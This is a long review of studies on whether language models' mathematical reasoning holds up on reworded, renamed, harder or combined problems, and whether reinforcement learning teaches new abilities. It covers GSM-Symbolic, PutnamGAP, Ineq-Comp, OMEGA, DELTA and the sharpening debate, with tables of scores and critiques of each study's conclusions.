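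Arithmetic errors could account for about two points of a drop of five to eight points. Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic was not the problem, because 98.3% of the calculations in Gemma2-9B's responses to the variants were correct, compared with 98.9% for GSM8K. If each question took four calculations and the model corrected no mistakes, 93.4% of its responses to the variants would be free of arithmetic errors, compared with 95.7% for GSM8K.

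Długosz and colleagues then changed the prompt to find out why the eight models did worse. They reworded the worked examples, added a list of the known quantities, or asked for a short program that another computer would run. The models responded differently:

- Phi-2 had no significant drop when it wrote programs, and its score on the variants rose from 39.7% to as much as 66.6%. It could apparently set up the calculations but not carry them out reliably.
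- Gemma 2B still dropped with reworded examples but not with the list of quantities. Długosz and colleagues suggest that it had been losing track of which number belonged to which object. The gap closed mainly because its score on the originals fell from 21% to 12%, however, so this is weak evidence.
- Llama 3 8B did much worse on everything with the reworded examples and often gave an empty answer, perhaps because it struggled with the unfamiliar format.
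- Gemma2-9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, dropped only with the original prompt, and larger numbers did not explain it. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for these two except patterns learned in training.

These diagnoses are tentative because each depends on a score on the same 100 originals. The study also covers only older open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Its scores on the originals differ from those of Mirzadeh and colleagues by up to 11 points, even among models without suspect entries. Different model versions or small differences in the prompts may explain this.

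GSM-Symbolic gives fair evidence that small models of the time scored a few points lower on new versions of familiar questions. It doesn't show that language models can't reason, and the scores of GPT-4o and o1-mini hardly changed in the original study.

### Renaming and rewriting Putnam problems

PutnamGAP has many more original problems than GSM-Symbolic, and they are much harder. Hao and colleagues gave 18 models one attempt at each of the 1,051 Putnam problems and at each of its five variants, four with new variable names and one with a new setting but the same plan. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

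| Model | Original | Descriptive names | Random letters | New setting, same plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 75.2 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| o3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.8 | 42.6 | 37.6 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 8.8 | 8.9 | 6.6 | 6.8 |

Renaming symbols with descriptive names made little difference. Misleading names and random letters lowered every model's score, usually by one to five points. Some of the "renamed" questions, like the one about the buoy, are identical to the originals, so the effect may be larger on problems that do contain renamed symbols.

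The plan-preserving rewrites had a larger effect, with a median drop of 10.3 points. Hao and colleagues stress that the gap between rewriting and renaming doesn't close for stronger models. That is true in percentage points, but stronger models have more points to lose. On the rewrites, the strongest models lost the smallest share of their original scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19%, o3 lost 25% and Claude Opus 4 lost 48%.

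Hao and colleagues also compared results problem by problem. The median model missed 40% of the problems it had solved in their original form after they were renamed, and 70% after plan-preserving rewriting. The average score can still drop by only a few points after renaming, because models also solve some renamed problems that they missed in the original.

Much of this is ordinary inconsistency. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, it will miss about half of the problems it solved the first time when it tries them again unchanged. Working out how much of the 40% is due to the new names would require the same figure for a repeat of the original question. The difference between 40% and 70% is more informative, because inconsistency affects both.

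Newer models showed the same pattern in a smaller test of 100 problems. Hao and colleagues had usable answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to both the original and rewritten versions of 76 problems. The model solved 43 originals and 25 rewrites. It failed the rewrites of 24 problems it had solved in their original form, and solved the rewrites of 6 it had missed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 20 to 26 points lower on the rewrites in each of three runs, so the drop doesn't come from one unlucky run.

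Scores could still drop because the rewritten problems are harder. Hao and colleagues repeated their comparison on the 537 pairs that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had rated equally hard, and the 18 models' average score fell only from 21.5% on the originals to 18.1% on the rewrites. The average drop over all problems is about 10 points, which implies about 17 points for the other pairs, where the rewrite was nearly always the harder version. On the 537 equal pairs, rewriting lowered scores by 3.4 points, while renaming lowered them by up to 2.0, depending on the kind of name.

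Most of the reported drop therefore seems to come from the rewritten problems being harder. The remaining 3.4 points are statistically significant, but flawed rewrites like the false identity described earlier could account for some of them. Hao and colleagues conclude that the main remaining weakness of language models in advanced mathematics is carrying a plan into a new setting, but their own check on difficulty makes this much less certain.

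### Does the start of a solution help?

If a model fails a rewritten problem because it can't find the plan, the beginning of a correct solution should help. Hao and colleagues tried this with four models on problems that each had solved in the original and missed as a variant. They gave the model the variant alone, the variant with the start of an expert's solution, or the variant with the start of the model's own successful solution, translated into the new names. They cut each solution off early, usually after its first equation, and removed anything that gave away the answer. The models then solved these shares of the problems:

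| Variant | No help | Start of expert solution | Start of own solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive names | 26.7% | 44.1% | 31.4% |
| Unrelated words | 22.8% | 41.3% | 30.7% |
| Misleading names | 24.8% | 37.6% | 30.1% |
| Random letters | 23.6% | 35.3% | 22.7% |
| New setting, same plan | 15.8% | 23.3% | not applicable |

The first column confirms that inconsistency is important. The models solved about a quarter of their failed renamed problems when they simply tried again.

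An expert's opening clearly helped the models with the renamed problems. In 90 cases a model succeeded with it and failed without it, and in 28 cases the reverse happened. Hao and colleagues found that the expert's opening often set the form of the answer or the choice of coordinates, which the model's own opening had not yet done. But GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the four models, usually did better with its own opening.

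For the rewritten problems, there were 15 successes and 6 reversals, which is not quite statistically significant. Hao and colleagues conclude that this kind of help works for renaming failures but largely not for rewriting failures. But the ratios of successes to reversals are fairly similar, 2.5 for rewriting and 3.2 for renaming, and the rewriting test was only about a quarter of the size. The gain in percentage points was smaller for rewriting, as expected if many of those problems are simply harder.

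They also translated the new names back and compared the wording of the solutions. Failed attempts at renamed problems shared less wording with the model's own original solution than successful attempts did. This is hard to interpret, because a wrong solution would normally differ from a right one anyway. In 63% of Claude Opus 4's failures with misleading names, its response was either very short or less than a quarter as long as its original solution, which suggests that it gave up rather than confused the variables.

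Other work from 2026 also suggests that changing only a problem's text has a limited effect on the best models. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 fixed kinds of textual change to AIME problems. According to Hao and colleagues' summary, it finds frontier models largely resilient, which agrees with the small effects of renaming in PutnamGAP. *GSM-Identity* (Negi, Puccetti and Esuli, 2026) similarly tests models on GSM8K problems transformed into equivalent ones.

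### Searching for the worst variants

All these scores are averages over variants that the researchers did not choose for difficulty. Mondorf and colleagues argue that such averages overstate robustness, because the tests may leave out the variants most likely to make a model fail. Their method, LPDS, searches for those variants.

For the search, Mondorf and colleagues measure how difficult a variant is for the model. They first collect 200 of the model's correct responses to other variants of the same template and record the network's average internal state for each one. They define the difficulty of a new variant as the statistical distance between the model's internal state as it answers and the 200 recorded states. This distance separates right from wrong answers fairly well. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM-Symbolic, a randomly chosen wrong response had a greater distance than a randomly chosen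 right one 80% of the time.

The program starts with one variant and changes one slot at a time, for example by replacing 30 shrimps per pan with 45. It filters the candidates using a measure that takes less compute and is based only on the question, and the model then answers the most promising ones and a few random ones. The program keeps the 16 variants with the greatest distance and repeats the process 15 times. After six rounds, Llama 3.1 8B failed every variant the program had kept for the typical template.

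Mondorf and colleagues then compared the average score on all the variants tried during the search with the score on an equal number of random ones:

| Model | Drop from originals, random variants | Drop from originals, search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7 points | 17.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2 points | 9.0 points |

They report that the search can produce drops up to five times as large as those from random sampling, though the ratios in these two cases are about two and four. Llama 3.1 70B was the most robust model, dropping only 2.3 points under the search. These are open models from 2024, and the method can't be applied directly to closed ones because it requires access to the network's internal states.

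The distance also depends on the model's response, and a response that has already gone wrong will tend to be far from the correct ones. The search therefore selects partly for wrong answers, not only for hard questions. Its results depend on its settings too, as a longer search would usually find more failures.

Whether to measure the average or the worst case depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants to know how often a model will solve ordinary problems from a family needs the average. The worst case matters more if an opponent can choose the question, or if a single error would do serious harm.

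The worst case, however, is too strict a test of whether a model has learned a skill. A model that solves 99% of the shrimp template's 2,096 combinations of numbers will still fail about 21, and a thorough enough search will find at least one. To have an even chance of no failures, the model would need an error rate of about one in 3,000. Most people who know how to solve the problem would fail this test, and a template with more combinations would be harder to pass just because it is larger.

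The search is more useful for finding out where a model fails. If the variants of the shrimp problem that the model does worst on all have a pan size of 45, the researcher can generate new variants with that pan size and compare the model's average on them with its average on other variants. A lower average on the new ones would show a real weakness. If the average is no lower, the search probably only found isolated mistakes.

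### Lean provers and simple inequalities

Zhao and colleagues tested models on Ineq-Comp, which requires them to write proofs that Lean accepts. They found that most provers did much worse on the joined and substituted variants than on the seed problems.

Kimina-Prover, with 7 billion parameters, solved 20 of the 25 AM-GM seeds within 3,200 attempts per problem, but only 16 of the substitution variants and 11 of the joined ones. Goedel-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved hardly any of the joined variants, even with many attempts. Kimina-Prover's four-problem drop from the seeds to the substitution variants could be due to chance, but the other two provers' sharp drop on the joined variants could not.

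DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which its developers trained to break problems into parts, did best. With the largest number of attempts, it scored 13 points lower on joined variants and 18 points lower on substitutions than on seeds. On the problems it could solve at all, about 50% of its attempts succeeded for seeds and 25% for variants. For joined variants, a drop of this size is about what we would expect if the prover proved each half separately, without using the fact that they are the same, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This doesn't explain its lower scores on substitutions, which have no second half.

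The number of attempts makes a large difference for some models. These are the AM-GM results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a general-purpose model that reasoned in ordinary language before writing its proof:

| Problems | 32 attempts | 3,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 48.8% | 60.0% |
| Two copies joined | 10.9% | 44.0% |
| Substitution | 21.1% | 44.0% |

The model seems almost unable to prove the joined variants in 32 attempts, but the gap shrinks from 38 points to 16 when it gets 3,200. For this model, joining two inequalities mostly makes a correct proof rarer rather than impossible.

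When Zhao and colleagues also put the formal proof of the seed in the prompt, all the models still did poorly on the variants, so proving the seed was not their main problem. This suggests, as Zhao and colleagues conclude, that the models are weak at combining or reusing results. Provers trained to turn a statement directly into a proof may also just be bad at using additional material in the prompt. OpenAI's o3, working in ordinary language, had little trouble breaking down problems of this kind, so the weakness seems specific to these provers and to formal proof. The provers all date from 2025 or earlier, and the results may not apply to those of late 2026.

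### Can training on variants fix the problem?

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a prover on automatically generated variants of some of the seeds. The prover got better at variants of those seeds but not at variants of new ones. They suggest that generalising to new seeds may need fundamental advances in model design or training.

One experiment can't support such a broad conclusion. The training variants all came from the 25 AM-GM seeds, and a prover could do well on them by learning how to handle those 25 problems. Increasing the number of seeds while keeping the number of training problems the same would test whether more variety helps.

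Mondorf and colleagues had more success with grade-school problems. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions to variants it had failed to solve. They drew these variants from about 70 of the 100 GSM-Symbolic templates and used about 15 other templates for the final test. The model's accuracy on the new templates rose from 69.3% to 72.9% after training on the easiest third of the variants, and to 83.0% after training on the hardest third.

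The test had few templates, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the model also improved on problems it had not trained on. The two experiments differ in the number of underlying problems, the kind of mathematics and what the model had to learn. Llama could already solve most of the new templates and mainly had to become more reliable, whereas the prover had to apply what it had learned about AM-GM variants to inequalities that often need other techniques.

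## Does training on simple problems carry over to harder and combined ones?

Training on simple problems usually helps with slightly harder problems of the same kind, but helps less as the gap widens. The evidence on combined skills is mixed, with nearly opposite results from OMEGA and DELTA, two benchmarks by overlapping teams. In most of these experiments, researchers trained a small open model with RLVR on easy problems from a generator, then tested it on settings they had kept out of training.

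### Harder problems of the same kind

For OMEGA, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on sets of 1,000 problems from difficulty levels 1 and 2. They tested it on 100 new problems from those levels and 100 from level 3. On logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to match people with houses, pets and so on, accuracy rose by 61 points at the trained levels and 53 points at level 3. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the trained levels and 8 points at level 3. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained an average of 51 points at the trained levels and 24 points on the harder problems.

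Sun and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier training included too little spatial reasoning for it to learn much geometry from rewards alone. Another possibility is that difficulty increases more from one level to the next in some families than in others. In the problems about distributing letters among containers, the paper's solver needs about 65 enumeration steps on average at level 2 and 180 at level 3. After training, both models still scored 0% on the harder problems in this family.

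Training on a wider range of levels didn't reliably help either. After training on levels 1 and 2 of the greatest-common-divisor problems, the model's accuracy at level 3 went from 6% to 10%, a gain of four problems in 100, which could easily be chance. After training on levels 1 to 4, its accuracy at level 5 was still 3%.

For DELTA, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on six families of bouncing-ball problems at once, with 1,000 Basic problems from each. The families have a rotating object, a rotating container, a moving container, gravity, several containers or several objects. The full-pass rate stayed near zero for most of the first 200 training steps, then jumped to about 70%. After 300 steps, the model had these full-pass rates on new problems:

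| Tier | Full-pass rate |
|---|---|
| Basic (the training tier) | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | under 10% |

Harder tiers have smaller containers and faster objects, so collisions are more frequent. In the gravity family, the container's diameter shrinks from 450 metres in Basic to 360 in Hard, while the typical speed triples from about 300 to 900 metres per second, so the object crosses the container nearly four times as often. If the model's programs passed 80% of the Basic problems and every crossing carried the same independent risk of error, they would pass about 43% of the Hard ones. They pass fewer than 10%, so extra collisions are probably not the whole explanation. Hard problems also have features that Basic ones lack, such as gravity that pulls at an angle and rotation that changes speed.

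In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had models find the shortest route on a map. They tested transfer to new maps separately from transfer to longer routes, which a single difficulty scale can easily mix up. The models did well on maps they had never seen but consistently failed on routes longer than those in training. *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*, which describes a test of the same design, compares transfer to new maps to learning to find short walks in New York and then doing the same with a map of Paris.

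Finding longer routes doesn't require a new principle, because every section of a shortest route is itself a shortest route between its two ends. Tong and colleagues attribute the failures on longer routes to "recursive instability", roughly meaning that the procedure breaks down as the model keeps reapplying it. If a 40-step route is no harder than two 20-step routes in a row, ordinary slips alone would lower a score of 95% on 20-step routes to about 90% on 40-step ones. A score far below 90% would mean that length itself causes additional errors.

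Tong and colleagues also compared the stages of training and found that the range of the training data limited what a model could solve. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but didn't extend that limit. Extra computation at test time raised scores, but models still failed on the longer routes.

### A method that disappears on harder problems

A model may also fail a harder problem because it stops using a method it has learned. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) reports what seems to be such a case. Each problem gives the model an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another. The model must find several inputs that produce this output.

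Suppose the function replaces each digit with the last digit of its square, and the output is 4961. The 4 must come from 2 or 8, the 9 from 3 or 7, the 6 from 4 or 6, and the 1 from 1 or 9. Any combination of these works, so there are 16 valid inputs, including 2341 and 8769. Pang and Wang call this kind of reasoning "derivation". The alternative, "enumeration", is to try whole strings until one works.

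Enumeration can work on short outputs. In this example, one in 625 four-digit strings is valid, so a solver that tries 800 different strings at random has about a 74% chance of finding at least one. With an eight-digit output, only about one string in 390,000 is valid, and the same number of tries has a 0.2% chance of success, while derivation only goes from four small steps to eight.

Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model used in the OMEGA experiments, on 50,000 problems made from 18 functions. The functions' outputs had four to six digits, and each problem asked for two inputs. A program ran the function on the inputs the model submitted and gave partial credit, with a penalty for submitting too many. For example, a model that submitted three inputs when asked for two, and got two right, would score two thirds.

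The ordinary test used six new functions but kept the same output lengths and number of answers. Of the four harder tests, one asked for three to six inputs, one used outputs of six to ten digits, one did both, and one used functions whose inputs and outputs have different lengths. Each test had 1,024 problems, so chance can't explain large differences between the scores.

On the ordinary test, the trained model answered about 90% of problems correctly, and Gemini 3.0 Flash classified 85% of its responses as using derivation. On the three hardest tests, that share fell below 50%. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the problems only required more inputs, but fell to 6% when inputs and outputs differed in length. In most of the failures, the model kept trying strings until it ran out of tokens.

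The fall in derivation on longer outputs is better evidence than the 6% score that the model abandoned a method it could have used, because the longer outputs come from the same kind of function and only have more digits to reverse. The 6% score is the most striking result, but none of the training functions changes the length of a string, so the model may not have known how to reverse one that does, and may have guessed as a last resort.

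Pang and Wang fixed this by adding an equal number of training problems that have only one answer. For example, if the function replaces each digit with the last digit of three times that digit, only 8327 produces 4961, and guessing 800 different strings finds it just 8% of the time. Guessing rarely earns a reward on such problems, so training more strongly favours working out the answer.

With this mixture, the model used derivation almost twice as often on the harder tests, and its accuracy on them improved substantially. Its accuracy on the ordinary test hardly changed. This is surprising because the tests ask for several answers, while the added problems ask for one. Further experiments suggested that the improvement did not come mainly from making the training problems more varied or harder.

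#### Why would a reward for the answer favour a better method?

Pang and Wang explain their result by counting how much information a solver needs. If there are N possible answers and M of them are correct, finding a correct one takes

D = log₂(N/M) bits

The four-digit example with squares takes about 9.3 bits, its eight-digit version takes 18.6, and the four-digit example with a single answer takes 13.3. If a problem takes D bits and a response has at most T steps, with at most b options at each step, then T × log₂ b must be at least D. Working out that the first digit is 2 or 8 rules out 80% of the strings, while testing a complete string that fails rules out only that string.

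Training can favour the more informative steps even though the reward depends only on the final answer. A standard form of reinforcement learning credits each step with the change it makes to the model's chance of eventually succeeding, given what it has written so far. A step that raises this chance from 20% to 50% gets a credit of 0.3. The credits for all the steps add up to the difference between the final result and the initial chance of success.

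The training method in these experiments is simpler. It compares whole attempts at the same problem and gives every token in an attempt the same credit. Pang and Wang prove that this has approximately the same effect on average, up to a scaling factor that depends on the success rate. Steps that make success more likely are more common in successful attempts, so training gradually reinforces them without anyone marking individual steps.

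This theory explains why derivation should work better than guessing when guesses are rarely right, but it doesn't predict which method a model will use on a problem unlike those in training. Pang and Wang tested its main prediction by cutting the response limit from 8,000 to 5,000 tokens, and separately by banning certain digits from certain positions. Both changes make guessing less rewarding, and both increased the use of derivation on the harder tests.

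Using derivation more often doesn't always make a model more accurate. The model used derivation most often when three quarters of its training problems had a single answer, but the model trained on an equal mixture was more accurate. The model with more single-answer practice often chose the right method and then made mistakes carrying it out, for instance in modular arithmetic. It had also had less practice at producing several different answers.

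Pang and Wang also tried to predict the model's choice of method from its internal state. For the original model, a simple classifier beat chance before the model had written any reasoning. For the model trained on the mixture, it did so only after the model had gone through the function's code. This suggests that the original model sometimes commits to a method too early. But a model has already processed the whole prompt when it starts to write, so the early signal could also reflect the particular output it has to reverse.

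The evidence for benefits outside this task is weaker. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the untrained model averaged 35.1%, the original trained model 35.9%, and the model trained on the mixture 39.8%. Much of the last gain comes from small tests such as AIME 2025, where the mixture-trained model solved three of the 30 questions and the original trained model solved none. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, training also went better when Pang and Wang added problems that the model had to solve in close to the fewest possible moves.

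### Problems meant to need a new method

In OMEGA's transformative tests, which are designed to make the familiar method fail, the trained model usually scored close to 0%. The matrix rank problems were an exception. Training raised accuracy on ordinary matrices by 56 points but lowered it on the test's special matrices from 70% to 40%.

Sun and colleagues see this as a sign that training can entrench a poor strategy. But row elimination, the method practised in training, also works on the special matrices, so a model that kept using it correctly would have improved. Sticking to that method therefore does not by itself explain the drop. Reading the model's solutions could show whether it made mistakes during elimination or guessed from the matrix's appearance. The test had at most 50 problems, so a drop of 30 points means at most 15 fewer correct answers.

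DELTA's version uses paths that repeat forever. In one construction, an object bounces between two concentric hexagons that rotate together. If the gap between their sides is 200 metres and the object moves at 200 metres per second, each crossing takes one second. If the hexagons turn by 60 degrees in that time, another side has taken the place of the last one when the object arrives, and the object bounces straight back. For polygons with n sides, the path repeats in this way if the polygons turn by a whole multiple of 360/n degrees during each crossing.

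The trained model's full-pass rate on such problems was near zero, and Sun and colleagues conclude that it can't discover new regularities of this kind. However, a correct simulation would handle these cases too, so the failures suggest that the model's programs were less general than their Basic scores imply. Besides the motion, the test changes the prompt format, and a scene with an inner hexagon would need code for an obstacle that none of the six training families contains. A fairer test would keep the training format and scenery and change only the starting conditions.

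### New combinations of practised skills

OMEGA tested whether training on two skills separately helps with problems that need both, and found that it usually helped little. Training often raised accuracy on the separate skills to 69% or more, and accuracy on one kind of polygon problem rose nearly 70 points from 13%. On problems that needed both skills, accuracy usually rose by six points or less, and it did not rise at all on problems combining greatest common divisors with polynomial roots.

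Two combinations were partial exceptions. After training on rotating polygons and on matching patterns in strings, the model's accuracy at counting rectangles inside a 12-sided polygon rose from 5% to 20%. Training on matrix rank and on the chance that shuffled letters stay in place raised accuracy on a combination of the two from 30% to 38%. When Sun and colleagues replaced both skills in each pair with less relevant ones, these scores fell to 2% and 12%. They conclude that composition works only when the skills are closely related. But these tests are just as small, so the rise from 30% to 38% is at most four more correct answers.

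In DELTA, by contrast, the model trained on the six bouncing-ball families separately, never in combination. After training, it passed 60–70% of the problems that combined a rotating container with a moving one, a moving container with gravity, or several containers with several objects, up from almost none before training.

Sun and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that parts of a program combine "structurally", while mathematical skills must combine "strategically". The rotating and moving container shows what they mean. If the container has n corners at distance R from its centre, the horizontal position of corner i at time t is

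x = c(t) + R cos(a(t) + 2πi/n)

Here c(t) is the horizontal position of the container's centre and a(t) is the angle through which the container has turned. Only a changes in the rotating family, and only c changes in the moving family. A program that allows for both changes can handle the combination without any new idea, because its collision code depends only on where the walls are.

This also suggests that the model, which trained on all six families at once, may have learned to write one general simulator that reads every feature in the scene description, whether or not the problem uses it. It would then have combined the skills during training, which is less impressive than combining them for the first time on a new problem. Checking whether the programs for purely rotating containers also contain code for moving centres would show if this happened.

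Two of the combinations may also be easier than they sound. Gravity in the basic problems is labelled "tiny" in the generator, and the default error tolerance in its tests is 50 pixels, so a program that ignored gravity might sometimes pass. In scenes with several containers, the containers never overlap, and an object inside one can't reach the others. The container that both rotates and moves provides better evidence, because both motions affect where and when the object hits a wall.

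#### Does training on single steps teach a model to chain them?

If structural composition were enough, a model that knows two functions should have little trouble applying one after the other. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using 25 string functions with meaningless names. For example, func_16 deletes any character that is the same as the one before it, and func_15 puts « » around every character. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b». The opposite order gives «a»«a»«b», because the marks separate the two a's.

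The experiment has two stages, which separate knowing the functions from knowing how to combine them. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solves problems about single functions with the code in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues then fine-tune the model on its correct solutions, with the code removed from the prompts, so it has to remember what each name stands for. In the second stage, the model sees only the functions' names. It practises with one group of functions and is tested on the other, so it knows every function in the test but hasn't practised combining them.

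When the second stage used reinforcement learning on single functions only, the model reached about 90% accuracy on single functions but stayed below 25% on pairs and scored close to zero on chains of three or more. If it had applied each function in turn with 90% accuracy, it would have got about 81% of the pairs right.

Training on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three functions from about 5% to 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on a chain longer than two. Accuracy still roughly halved between three and four functions and was only a few per cent at five. Some of this drop may come from longer strings rather than deeper nesting, since a function such as func_15 triples the length of its input, which leaves the next function with more to process.

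Supervised training on pairs did much worse. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on correct solutions to the pair problems, and its accuracy on chains of three improved by less than one point. They conclude that the model needs both reinforcement learning and composed problems. Reinforcement learning differs from their supervised method in at least two ways, since it uses new attempts from the model as it improves and also learns from failures. The comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

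The skill of combining functions partly carried over to another task. After reinforcement learning on string functions, a model that already knew Countdown's basic operations solved 35% of the Countdown problems that required three operations, although it had never trained on combining them. The model's errors on string problems also suggest a real change in how it handled combinations. After training on pairs of functions, it rarely ignored the nesting or misread the order of the functions, and 55% of its remaining failures were mistakes on single functions.

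#### How much practice at combining does a model need?

Several later studies support the idea that composed problems are valuable in training. *Composition-RL* gives these scores on chains of three problems, after training on either the original, unchained problems or chains of two:

| Model size (parameters) | Original problems | Chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
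| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on composed tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on the individual skills may not be enough for composed tasks. It recommends that developers put more weight on problems with several checkable steps and less on isolated drills.

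Park and colleagues trained models on Countdown problems, which all involve several operations, and found that the models generalised to problems with more numbers and to solution shapes not seen in training. The models learned balanced solutions such as (2 + 3) × (4 + 6) before deeply nested ones. Solutions with most of the nesting on the right, such as 2 + (3 × (6 − 4)), remained fragile even at the same nesting depth.

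In *Select and Improve*, reinforcement learning on finite-field chains of three to five parts helped greatly if the model had already seen worked examples of two-part chains in supervised training. Without such examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills and was training on composed problems. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model needed no worked examples of composition.

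The length of the training chains might account for the difference. Yuan and colleagues began with two-part chains, which their model could probably solve sometimes. A model that starts on chains of three to five parts may never complete one, in which case reinforcement learning would have no successful attempts to reinforce. Starting the finite-field model on two-part chains, without worked examples, would test this explanation.

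### Which differences could explain the disagreement?

The main training experiments differ in nearly every respect:

| Experiment | Model | Rewarded for | Trained on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMEGA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Correct answer | Two skills, each in separate problems | Problems that need both skills |
| DELTA | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Passing every test | Six kinds of scene, each in separate problems | Scenes that combine two kinds |
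| Nested string functions | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Correct output | Single functions, pairs or both | Chains of up to six other functions |
| Inverted string functions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Share of answers that are correct | One function per problem, two answers | New functions, longer outputs, more answers |

The last experiment shows that a model can reach high accuracy on a skill and still switch to a worse method when the problem changes. It doesn't test composition, but it implies that high scores on OMEGA's separate skills don't guarantee that the model will use the same methods on a combined problem.

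OMEGA and DELTA may disagree because they used different models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct is newer than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and may have started with better programming skills, but no one has reported training both models on both benchmarks. The reward is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since neither paper gives credit for partly correct solutions or individual steps.

The evidence is stronger for the choice of training problems. Yuan and colleagues kept the model, reward and functions the same and changed only whether the second stage included pairs. Including them took composition from almost absent to moderately successful. They suggest that OMEGA's model also failed because nothing in its training rewarded combining skills. This can't be the full explanation, since DELTA's training problems didn't combine skills either. It fits both benchmarks only if DELTA's model had learned to combine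 features in some other way, perhaps by writing general simulators.

DELTA's distinction between structural and strategic composition also doesn't fit the other results well. Applying one function after another is clearly structural, yet training on single functions didn't teach the model to do it. The networks in TranSGrid also struggled with combinations of familiar moves. DELTA's task may be easier because the model can write a program with a rule for each motion, and running the program computes how the motions interact. With the string functions, the model has to keep track of every intermediate result itself.

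OMEGA's tests also differ from its training problems in much more than the combination of skills. In one training family, the solver is given a hexagon with coloured corners and must find how many blue corners a rotation can move to places that were red. In another, the solver must find the probability that shuffled letters stay in place. In the combined problem, the corners of an octagon are coloured at random, and the solver must find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place that was red. This requires a way to count the suitable colourings among all 256, which neither training family teaches. In DELTA, by contrast, the combined problems come from the same generator as the training problems and use the same instructions.

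This difference in the tests, together with the lack of composed training problems, seems the most likely reason for OMEGA's poor results. Adding composed problems might not be enough, because Ineq-Comp's prover trained on joined inequalities and still didn't improve on variants of new seeds. But that prover had supervised training, which also failed in the string experiment.

A more decisive experiment would train one model on many pairs of OMEGA's skills and test it on unseen pairs, with a generator writing both sets in the same format. If the model succeeded, its earlier failure came from the training problems or the unfamiliar tests. If it still failed while a similar experiment with string functions succeeded, that would greatly strengthen the case that mathematical skills are especially hard to combine.

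## Can training teach a family that the model never solved before?

Reinforcement learning has taken a small model from no observed successes on a family of puzzles to solving nearly all of them. This doesn't prove that the model learned a new ability, because a model that fails every attempt in a test may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts, and training can build on such rare successes. Researchers therefore disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

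### The dispute over sharpening

The case that training only makes models more reliable at problems they could already solve, often called sharpening, rests mainly on pass@k results. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RLVR-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions raised scores at every number of attempts.

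Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' successes. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that a base model solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also argue that the trained models' reasoning already existed in the base models, but part of their evidence is limited because they compared the likelihood of responses on only two problems.

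Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared which individual questions models solved instead of their average scores. One of the models they tested was ProRL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it for unusually long and reported that it could solve problems that its base model couldn't. With at least 1,024 attempts per question, the second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model didn't, but failed to solve 175 that the base model did. Both models solved another 2,388. Chance alone can't explain the imbalance, because if training had changed nothing, rare successes would appear and disappear about equally often.

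Some of the questions came from Reasoning Gym, a library of problem generators. These are the results for four of its families:

| Family | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Base, 1,024 attempts | ProRL, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 48% | 100% |
| Colouring a network of 20 points | 0% | 88% | 41% | 100% |
| Moving boxes | 2% | 10% | 25% | 37% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 40% | 30% |

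The base model solved every dice problem when it had 8,192 attempts, and 90% of the colouring problems when it had 4,096, although the results with one attempt make it look as if training created both skills from nothing. Both scores rise more steeply near the highest numbers of attempts than independent attempts should produce on average, so the exact figures are uncertain. On moving boxes, ProRL still led the base model by 49% to 35% at 16,384 attempts. On counting legs, it could no longer solve some problems that the base model could.

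Taken strictly, the claim that training adds nothing new is impossible to refute. A language model normally gives every possible next token some probability, so every finite program has some chance of appearing. Suppose a right answer has probability c, and training multiplies the weight of every right answer by w. The new chance of a right answer is

wc / (1 − c + wc)

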